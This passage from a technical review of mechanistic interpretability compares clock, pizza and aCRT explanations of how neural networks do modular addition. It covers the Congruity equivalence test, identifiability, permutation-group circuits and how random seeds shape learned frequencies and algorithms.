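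Nguyen's work on multiplication shows that real networks can fail such a test. Nguyen trained a transformer to multiply nonzero numbers modulo 113 and looked for neurons with more than 85% of their Fourier energy at one frequency. None of the 512 neurons qualified with the numbers in their usual order. Nguyen then relabelled each number with the exponent of 3 that produces it modulo 113, which turns multiplication into addition of exponents, and 496 neurons qualified. This relabelling has a clear mathematical reason, but the test would mean much less if researchers could try arbitrary orders until waves appeared.

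Several possible results would count against the aCRT or its extension to other groups:

- Accurate networks with learned embeddings could contain first-layer neurons that each need many unrelated frequencies, so that replacing their inputs with single waves ruins the answers.
- The number of frequencies could grow in proportion to n, or to a power of n, while the network's width stays fixed.
- The clusters could depend on one another. For example, a network might use one frequency to decide how to interpret another, in which case the logits would not be a sum of separate contributions.
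- Networks trained on some other group could ignore both cosets and approximate cosets. This would refute the group's conjecture about group operations in general, provided that the researchers had fixed the meaning of "approximate" beforehand.

The one-layer perceptrons without an embedding table are nearly a counterexample because they use every frequency. McCracken's group excludes them from the claim.

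None of these tests would distinguish clocks from pizzas, because both use waves, a few frequencies and a sum over clusters. The aCRT could pass them all without settling the dispute over how a cluster combines a and b.

### Comparing algorithms without naming them

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a way of checking whether two networks share an algorithm without first working out what the algorithm is. In the paper, an interpretation is a simplified causal description of a network, and any network that fits the description is an implementation of it. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

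To allow for approximate matches, Sun and Toneva measure the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of implementations. This is the largest distance from any network in either set to the nearest network in the other. If it is below some threshold ε, the interpretations are equivalent to within ε.

Nobody can list all the implementations of an interpretation, so the researchers estimate equivalence with a procedure called Congruity. It starts from two networks and makes altered copies of each by changing parts that do not affect the behavior under study. In each round, it checks whether the first network's internal representations are at least as close to those of its own copy as to those of the second network. If so, it adds a point. It then does the same for the second network. After n rounds with a total of s points,

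congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

The distance between two networks is the error that remains after the best linear map from one network's representations to the other's, measured in both directions. If the networks share an interpretation, a network's own copy should be no closer to it than the other network is. Each check then yields a point about half the time, so s is close to n and congruity is close to 1. If the interpretations differ, the copy should always be closer, so s is 2n and congruity is 0.

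Sun and Toneva calibrated the procedure on a task for which they knew the right verdicts, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for the task by hand. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways, such as testing whether neighboring numbers all differ by the same amount. The other two look for duplicates. They compiled each program into a transformer and trained 100 variants of it, with two to six layers and embeddings of 32 to 2,048 numbers.

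Congruity was high for variants of the same program and significantly lower for different programs. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding programs. The score can therefore measure partial similarity, which could be useful for comparing two circuits that share their first and last steps.

The calibration was relatively easy, however, because the researchers trained the variants to match the original program's internal steps. Networks that learn a task independently may have less similar representations even when they share an algorithm. A test on pretrained language models is more encouraging. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits to work out who received an object in a sentence. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

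### Why the level has to come first

The test does not determine which level of description is right. Sun and Toneva prove that unless the level is fixed, any two networks with the same outputs on a task count as equivalent.

One way to get this result is to describe each network as a single step from input to output, which makes the two descriptions identical. Another is to build a third network that runs both originals side by side and averages their outputs, so that each original is a valid description of the third. A stranger way uses parts of a network that don't affect its output. A single unused real number can, in principle, encode the values of all the variables in another network, which allows a perfect but useless translation between the two.

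At the coarsest level, a perfect clock and a perfect pizza are equivalent if only the chosen answer counts as output. At the finest level, where the description includes every weight, two clocks trained from different seeds are different algorithms. Sun and Toneva call the spread of an interpretation's implementations its compression. A more general description has more implementations, so two networks are more likely to share it. The aCRT is more general than either the clock or the pizza, so sharing it is weaker evidence that two networks use the same algorithm.

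### Trying the test on clocks and pizzas

Sun and Toneva did not test networks trained on modular addition, and none of the three main papers on clocks and pizzas reports a congruity score. Running the test would require several choices that could decide the result.

The experimenter would first have to deal with frequency. A linear map cannot turn a wave of frequency 3 into one of frequency 17, so two pizzas that use different circles would look unrelated. The experimenter could avoid this by comparing one circle at a time and relabelling the numbers so that both circles have frequency 1. Riemenschneider and Frank support this step by showing that multiplying every number by the same nonzero k leaves all the sums modulo a prime correct, so the task is the same under each of these labellings. Relabelling can always match the frequencies of two single circles, but it can match two networks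 with several circles each only if their frequencies are in proportion.

The choice of layer matters even more. At the input to the first ReLU layer, a linear map from an exact clock to an exact pizza explains none of the variance, because their waves are uncorrelated. At the logits, it explains 81%. The test could therefore classify the same two circuits as unrelated at one layer and similar at another. (The published clock and pizza models both have discs at the first of these points, so they should look much more alike there than the exact formulas do.)

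The score also depends on the alterations used to produce the copies. If these alterations are very small, each network will be closer to its own copy than to any other network, and even two pizza networks will seem to use different algorithms. Networks trained from other seeds would give a more realistic spread, but using them as copies assumes that all networks with trainable attention share an interpretation, which is in doubt.

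Attention poses a further difficulty. Suppose an experimenter fixes a trained clock model's attention weights at ½ and the model still answers every pair correctly. By Sun and Toneva's rule, the variation in the weights is then an unimportant part, so the altered network implements the original's algorithm. But it also has uniform attention, the defining feature of the networks that supposedly learn pizzas. Whether the rule applies depends on what counts as behavior. If the experimenter also requires the right answer's lead over the other answers to stay the same for every pair, the altered network may not meet that requirement.

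### When several explanations fit one network

Sun and Toneva compare sets of implementations partly because several explanations can fit a single network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated how often this happens. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit inside it.

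They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit's neuron activity was consistent with 535.8 different combinations of logic gates. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

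Larger networks made the problem worse. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

Méloux's group says that an interpretation method lacks identifiability when incompatible explanations meet its standards equally well. Two explanations are incompatible if they cover the same behavior with the same kind of simplification but differ in the algorithm or in which parts of the network carry it out. By this definition, the aCRT and the clock can both be true of one network, because they simplify it to different degrees. The clock and the pizza are incompatible when they describe the same circle in the same network.

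The problem is probably milder for modular addition than for XOR. XOR has only four possible inputs, and a logic gate has to sort a neuron's activity into just two groups. The clock and pizza formulas have to match 205,379 logits with two adjustable numbers, and the pizza formula fit Model A's isolated circles clearly better. But the mixed results on Yip's network show that the problem remains.

Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. One could accept any explanation that predicts a network's behavior and helps people control it. They point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions. The clock and the pizza, by contrast, predict different errors when a network loses some of its circles, so even someone who cares only about prediction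 can use experiments to choose between them for a given circle.

### A parallel dispute about permutations

A similar dispute arose over networks that combine permutations, and later work resolved part of it. The 120 ways of reordering five objects form a group called S₅. A representation of this group assigns a matrix to each reordering, so that performing two reorderings in turn corresponds to multiplying their matrices. A representation is irreducible if it does not split into smaller independent ones. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, with one representation per frequency.

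Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks trained on such groups store these matrices, multiply them using ReLU, and convert the product into an answer. They presented Nanda's algorithm for addition as a special case. Stander and colleagues recreated the experiments and concluded instead that the networks work with cosets. McCracken's group took this to refute the matrix account.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that both earlier groups had missed. The networks learn a small set of vectors that the matrices only permute. In the most common case for S₅, the set has five vectors, evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions. Each neuron's response depends on where a reordering sends one particular vector, measured along a fixed direction.

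This explains both sets of findings. The reorderings that send the vector to the same place form a coset, and they all produce the same response. The response is also a weighted sum of the matrix's entries, as Chughtai's group had observed. Wu and colleagues prove that any neuron input with both properties has the structure they describe, and the neuron inputs had both properties in all the networks they examined. The earlier accounts were right about individual neurons but did not explain how the neurons work together.

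The new account also explains why networks learn one of S₅'s two four-dimensional irreducible representations far more often than the other, even though the two look equally complex. The smallest set of shuffled vectors has five members for the common representation and ten for the rare one. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so the common representation takes 25 neurons and the rare one takes 100.

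Wu's group thus reconciled two accounts by adding detail that also explained something new. McCracken's group leaves detail out to reconcile the clock and the pizza. This can be just as legitimate, and it yields a prediction about the number of frequencies, but it can't explain why the logits depend on a − b in some networks and not in others.

### Proof as a test of an explanation

Wu and colleagues tested the rival accounts by writing programs that take a network's weights and an explanation and prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Each program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. For each pair of inputs, it compares how far the right answer's logit leads the others in the idealized network with the largest possible discrepancy between the two networks' logits. If the lead is larger, the real network must answer correctly. A good explanation should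 make the program faster than trying every input.

For 100 networks trained on S₅, trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average and confirmed 100% accuracy. The program based on shuffled vectors took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. It gave no guarantee for roughly half, and inspection showed that many of these networks departed from the explanation. The program based on cosets gave no guarantee for any network.

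The group does not treat a failed proof as strong evidence against an explanation, because the proof itself may be clumsy. But they found that the usual experiments can be too easy to pass. When they repeated Stander's interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, the results were in the same direction as before. Similarly, McCracken's replacement of neurons with simple waves shows that the waves are enough to produce correct answers, but not how the network combines them.

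Yip's group has calculated error bounds of this kind for networks with uniform attention. Someone could extend the calculation to trainable attention and apply one program, built on one explanation, to both kinds of network. Tight bounds for both would be strong evidence that the two kinds of network share a mechanism at the level of detail the explanation provides.

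## What the seed decides

If the clock and the pizza are different algorithms, a network's random seed may determine which it learns. If both are versions of the aCRT, the seed can change only details such as the frequencies. Zhong and colleagues hold that the seed matters. In their abstract, they attribute the choice of algorithm to small changes in both settings and initial weights, and in their list of limitations they mention differences "across architectures and seeds." But most of their evidence concerns the settings.

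### Three sources of variation

Networks can differ because of their architecture and training settings, such as width, attention rate and weight decay. Networks with identical settings can still differ because of the seed. The circuits inside a single network can also differ, for example if one circle works like a clock and another like a pizza.

Besides the initial weights, the seed can determine which pairs go into the training set and, when training uses small batches, the order in which the network sees them. In their replacement experiments, McCracken and colleagues changed both the initial weights and the training pairs from one seed to the next. So a difference between seeds is not always caused by the initial weights. To isolate their effect, an experimenter would have to keep the training pairs and their order the same.

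A score for a whole network can hide differences between its circuits. In Model A these differences are small, since the pizza formula fits its three main circles about equally well. Nanda's network is more mixed, because its attention supplied useful products at only two of its five frequencies. Attention could not have covered all five, since each of the four heads could supply products at one frequency at most. The seed may determine which circles get these products, but testing that would take more than one network.

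### What the 2023 sweep can show

In the sweeps by Zhong's group, every run had a new seed and a newly drawn attention rate, and in one sweep the width changed too, so any two runs that ended with different algorithms also had different settings. The main sign of a seed effect is that, near the boundary between the two algorithms, runs with almost the same settings can learn different algorithms.

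The size of this effect depends on how quickly the odds of a clock change on either side of the boundary, which the line itself does not show. For the chance of a clock to rise from 5% to 95%, the odds must double about eight and a half times. If they double with every increase of 0.01 in the attention rate, the seed makes a real difference only in a band about 0.085 wide. If each doubling takes an increase of 0.1, the band is 0.85 wide and covers most of the range. Zhong and colleagues plotted the runs and the line but did not report how quickly the odds change.

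Knowing the steepness would still not settle the matter. The main plots leave out the successful one-layer networks without circular embeddings, about two thirds of the total, and the seed may help determine which networks those are. A network close to a cut-off can also change class when its score shifts slightly, without any real change in how it adds.

### Runs repeated at fixed settings

Two sets of runs in the 2023 paper avoid this confound. In one, finding a pizza at width 1,024 with ordinary attention took several tries. If the other tries produced clocks, they are direct evidence that the seed can select the algorithm, but they may instead have produced non-circular networks or failed to reach full accuracy.

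The other set is the perceptrons. Zhong's group trained each design repeatedly with the same width and training settings, so any spread within a design must come from the seed. The group described the results of three of the designs as "radically different," so the architecture mattered too. But none of these networks has attention, so we cannot tell from them whether the seed determines whether a transformer relies on attention or the ReLU layer.

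The best evidence comes from Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues. According to their appendix, they trained 703 networks of each architecture, using the same settings for every network of that architecture. The trainable-attention networks varied widely on both of the 2023 scores. Only the seed differed between them, so it must account for that spread.

The MMDs between the two kinds of transformer give a rough estimate of how much the seed contributes. On gradient symmetricity, their averages are about two standard deviations apart, so the difference between the kinds would account for about half of the total variance and the seed for the other half. On distance irrelevance, the averages are only about half a standard deviation apart, so the seed would account for about 94%. The difference between the kinds also includes the effects of their different learning rates and weight decay.

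At these settings, the seed affected how the right answer's logit varied with a − b more than the type of attention did. The trainable-attention networks may form one broad group instead of two, so this result doesn't show that the seed determines which of two algorithms a network learns.

An experimenter who trained networks with many seeds at each of several settings and scored every circle could divide the variance in scores into parts due to the settings, the seed, and differences between circles in the same network.

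### What varies if the scheme is shared

Even if every network follows the aCRT, much still depends on the seed. The figures below come from McCracken's group, except those for second-order neurons, which come from Moisescu-Pareja's group.

| Feature | Reported variation |
|---|---|
| Which frequencies | Each of the 45 frequencies appears in about 10% of MLPs trained modulo 91 |
| How many frequencies | Three to eight in the transformers Nanda's group studied; about 4.5 on average in MLPs trained modulo 91 |
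| Phases within a cluster | Evenly spread in a grid about half the time, irregular otherwise |
| Fine-tuning neurons | Present in about 25% of MLPs trained modulo 91 |
| Second-order neurons | "A few" in trainable-attention networks, with no percentage given |
| Secondary frequencies | Present in some neurons at a width of 512, and fading as width rises to 16,384 |

Secondary frequencies depend on width as well as the seed. McCracken and colleagues do not know how the training settings affect the share of networks with fine-tuning neurons, so the 25% figure may not hold under other settings.

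The choice of frequencies is random but not independent. Networks that had learned frequency 2 were less likely to have learned 1 or 4, and those with frequency 7 were less likely to have 14 or 42. (The paper has 43 instead of 42, but the relation it gives, that twice the frequency equals −7 modulo 91, holds only for 42.)

These pairs are poor at separating the right answer from the wrong ones. With frequencies 2 and 4, weighted equally, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores 1.988. With frequencies 2 and 41, the best wrong answer scores 1.775, so the right answer's lead is about 19 times larger. Frequencies 7, 14 and 42 are even worse, because their waves depend only on the remainder modulo 13. Any number of such frequencies would leave seven candidates tied.

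The pattern may differ in pizza networks. McCracken's group reports the pair counts only for MLPs, which concatenated their embeddings and so had no weak spots when two inputs were at opposite points on a circle. In a uniform-attention network, a doubled frequency compensates for those weak spots, so training may be more likely to keep it.

Two networks with different seeds will often have few frequencies in common. For n = 59, if each network uses five of the 29 distinct frequencies, chosen at random, two networks would share 0.86 frequencies on average, and about 36% of pairs would share none. Relabelling the numbers would turn one network's set of frequencies into the other's for only one in 4,095 such pairs.

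The exact phases matter less in a large cluster than in a small one. Individual neurons may peak at different inputs in every run, but if their phases cover the circle well, the cluster's total output is almost the same. McCracken's group shows an even grid in a cluster of 14 neurons and an irregular arrangement in another, and does not know why training produces one or the other.

### How initial weights favor a frequency

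A neuron's initial weights are a mixture of all the available frequencies, and training usually leaves it with one. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains which frequency survives. Each frequency starts with some strength in the neuron's input and output weights, and with some misalignment between their phases. The phases are perfectly aligned when the output phase is twice the input phase, the same relation that Yip's group found in trained transformers. Stronger and better aligned frequencies grow faster, so a small early advantage becomes a large one. The researchers prove this for the early part of training, in networks that start from small weights and square each neuron's input instead of applying ReLU. Under these conditions, neither the neurons nor the frequencies within a neuron affect one another's growth. For a trained ReLU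 network, they observe the end result, in which each of the 512 neurons has a single frequency and an output phase twice its input phase.

This explains how the seed assigns a frequency to each neuron, but not how it selects the handful that a whole network uses. The ReLU network in He's paper added modulo 23, which has only 11 distinct frequencies, and its neurons covered all of them. With about 46 neurons per frequency, the seed changed which neurons had which frequency but not which frequencies the network used. The network also had no embedding table. Transformers learn one, and all their neurons read from it, so a frequency that becomes strong in the table is available to every neuron. The proof's assumption that neurons develop independently then no longer holds. Zhong's group conjectured something similar about Model A's main circles but did not test it.

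### Multiplication in four seeds out of five

Nguyen's work on multiplication modulo 113 is one of the few to estimate how often a mechanism recurs across seeds. Nguyen trained the same architecture from several seeds and found the same mechanism, which adds the numbers' exponents on circles, in about 80% of them. The networks used different frequencies, but their embeddings were similarly concentrated on a few. Networks trained on ten primes from 59 to 113 also showed the pattern, with four to seven main frequencies each.

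Nguyen calls the mechanism universal, which is hard to reconcile with an 80% success rate. The paper does not give the number of seeds, so the precision of that rate is unknown. Four successes in five runs would be consistent with a true rate from 28% to 99%, while 80 in 100 would narrow the range to between 71% and 87%.

The paper also doesn't describe the remaining 20%. Some of those networks may not have generalized by the end of training. In the main run, test error fell sharply between epochs 9,000 and 14,000 of 40,000, and a network that learned more slowly could have missed that drop before training ended. Others may have used the same circles but narrowly missed a threshold for sparsity. The most interesting possibility is that some multiplied correctly without concentrating on a few frequencies, which would be evidence of a different solution under the same settings. Reporting each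 seed's test accuracy alongside its spectrum would distinguish these cases.

The 80% that shared the mechanism may not all use the same circuit. Nguyen looked for sparse frequencies and for neurons tuned to one of them, and both clocks and pizzas have these. The result supports a common scheme at about the aCRT's level of detail, but it doesn't show whether attention or the ReLU layer combined the two exponents.

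### Are seeds rotations of one another?

Two networks can store the same features along different directions in their internal space. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) proposes that this is the main difference between networks trained from different seeds. If so, rotating one network's activations should line them up with another's. McCann tested this on nine seeds of Pythia-70m, a small language model, and on tiny transformers trained to match brackets, but not on modular addition.

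McCann used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break a model's activations into many features, with only a few active at once, and rebuild the activations from those features. At most of the points McCann tested, an autoencoder trained on one Pythia seed reconstructed another seed's activations less accurately than guessing the average activation would. McCann then used one batch of text to fit a single rotation between the two seeds at each point. With these rotations, the autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

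This is weaker evidence for shared features than it seems. In the bracket-matching model, an autoencoder also reconstructed 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise that had the same average and correlations as real activations. Good reconstruction after a rotation may therefore show only that the activations of two seeds have a similar overall spread.

A more direct test is to check whether a feature is active on the same inputs in both seeds. In Pythia, the correlation was close to zero before the rotation and averaged between 0.25 and 0.44 afterwards, depending on the layer, so the rotation recovered only part of the match. In the bracket-matching models, McCann also used one seed to predict how much damage removing each component would do in another seed. These predictions correlated with the measured damage at only 0.52 to 0.69, even after McCann had aligned the weights as closely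 as possible.

The directions that autoencoders for different Pythia seeds used to rebuild activations already matched closely before any rotation, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9 in the middle layers. Unrelated directions would score below 0.2. This is puzzling because if one seed's activations are a random rotation of another's, the directions learned from them should be rotated too. McCann thinks the mismatch is only in how the autoencoder reads activations, but this does not explain why the directions it writes agree.

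For modular addition, a rotation can explain at most part of the difference between seeds. It can move a circle to a different plane in the 128-dimensional embedding space, but, like any linear map, it cannot change the circle's frequency. A rotation might therefore relate two networks that learned the same frequencies, but not two that learned different ones, even if both use the same algorithm. A rotation also cannot turn a pure clock into a pure pizza at the input to the ReLU layer.

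### Carrying an interpretation to another network

On Zhong's account, a researcher who has worked out how one network adds must find out which algorithm each of a new network's circles uses before applying the explanation to that network, even if only the seed has changed. If the settings are far from the boundary, one algorithm is much more likely, but near the boundary every network needs checking. The difference matters in practice because clocks and pizzas should make different errors when some of their circles are damaged.

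On McCracken's account, the outline of the explanation carries over immediately. The researcher uses a Fourier transform to find the new frequencies and the neurons that belong to each, and can then expect the clusters to add up to the right answer. The researcher would have to measure again which pairs of inputs have the smallest lead, because the outline does not predict them.

On Moisescu-Pareja's account, more of what a researcher learns from one network applies to the next. A new transformer should have a disc for each frequency in its first layer, since almost all the clusters in their experiments had one. But the researcher still needs to measure the later steps, because how strongly the logits depended on a − b varied so much between seeds with trainable attention.

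Some findings about one network do not hold for others, even if all the networks share one algorithm. The attacks in *Attacking the Representation Manifold* transferred only between networks that shared frequencies. So if over a third of network pairs share no frequencies, a weakness found in one network will often be absent from another.

For modular addition, these accounts require similar amounts of work, because finding the frequencies and fitting both the clock and pizza formulas to each circle is easy. The difference would be much greater in a language model, where researchers have no short list of formulas to try. If the seed changed only frequencies or directions, they could reuse most of an explanation after a simple alignment. If it could also change the algorithm, they would have to retest the explanation's causal claims in every new model. McCann's weak predictions of what happens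 when a component is removed suggest that they should retest those claims anyway.
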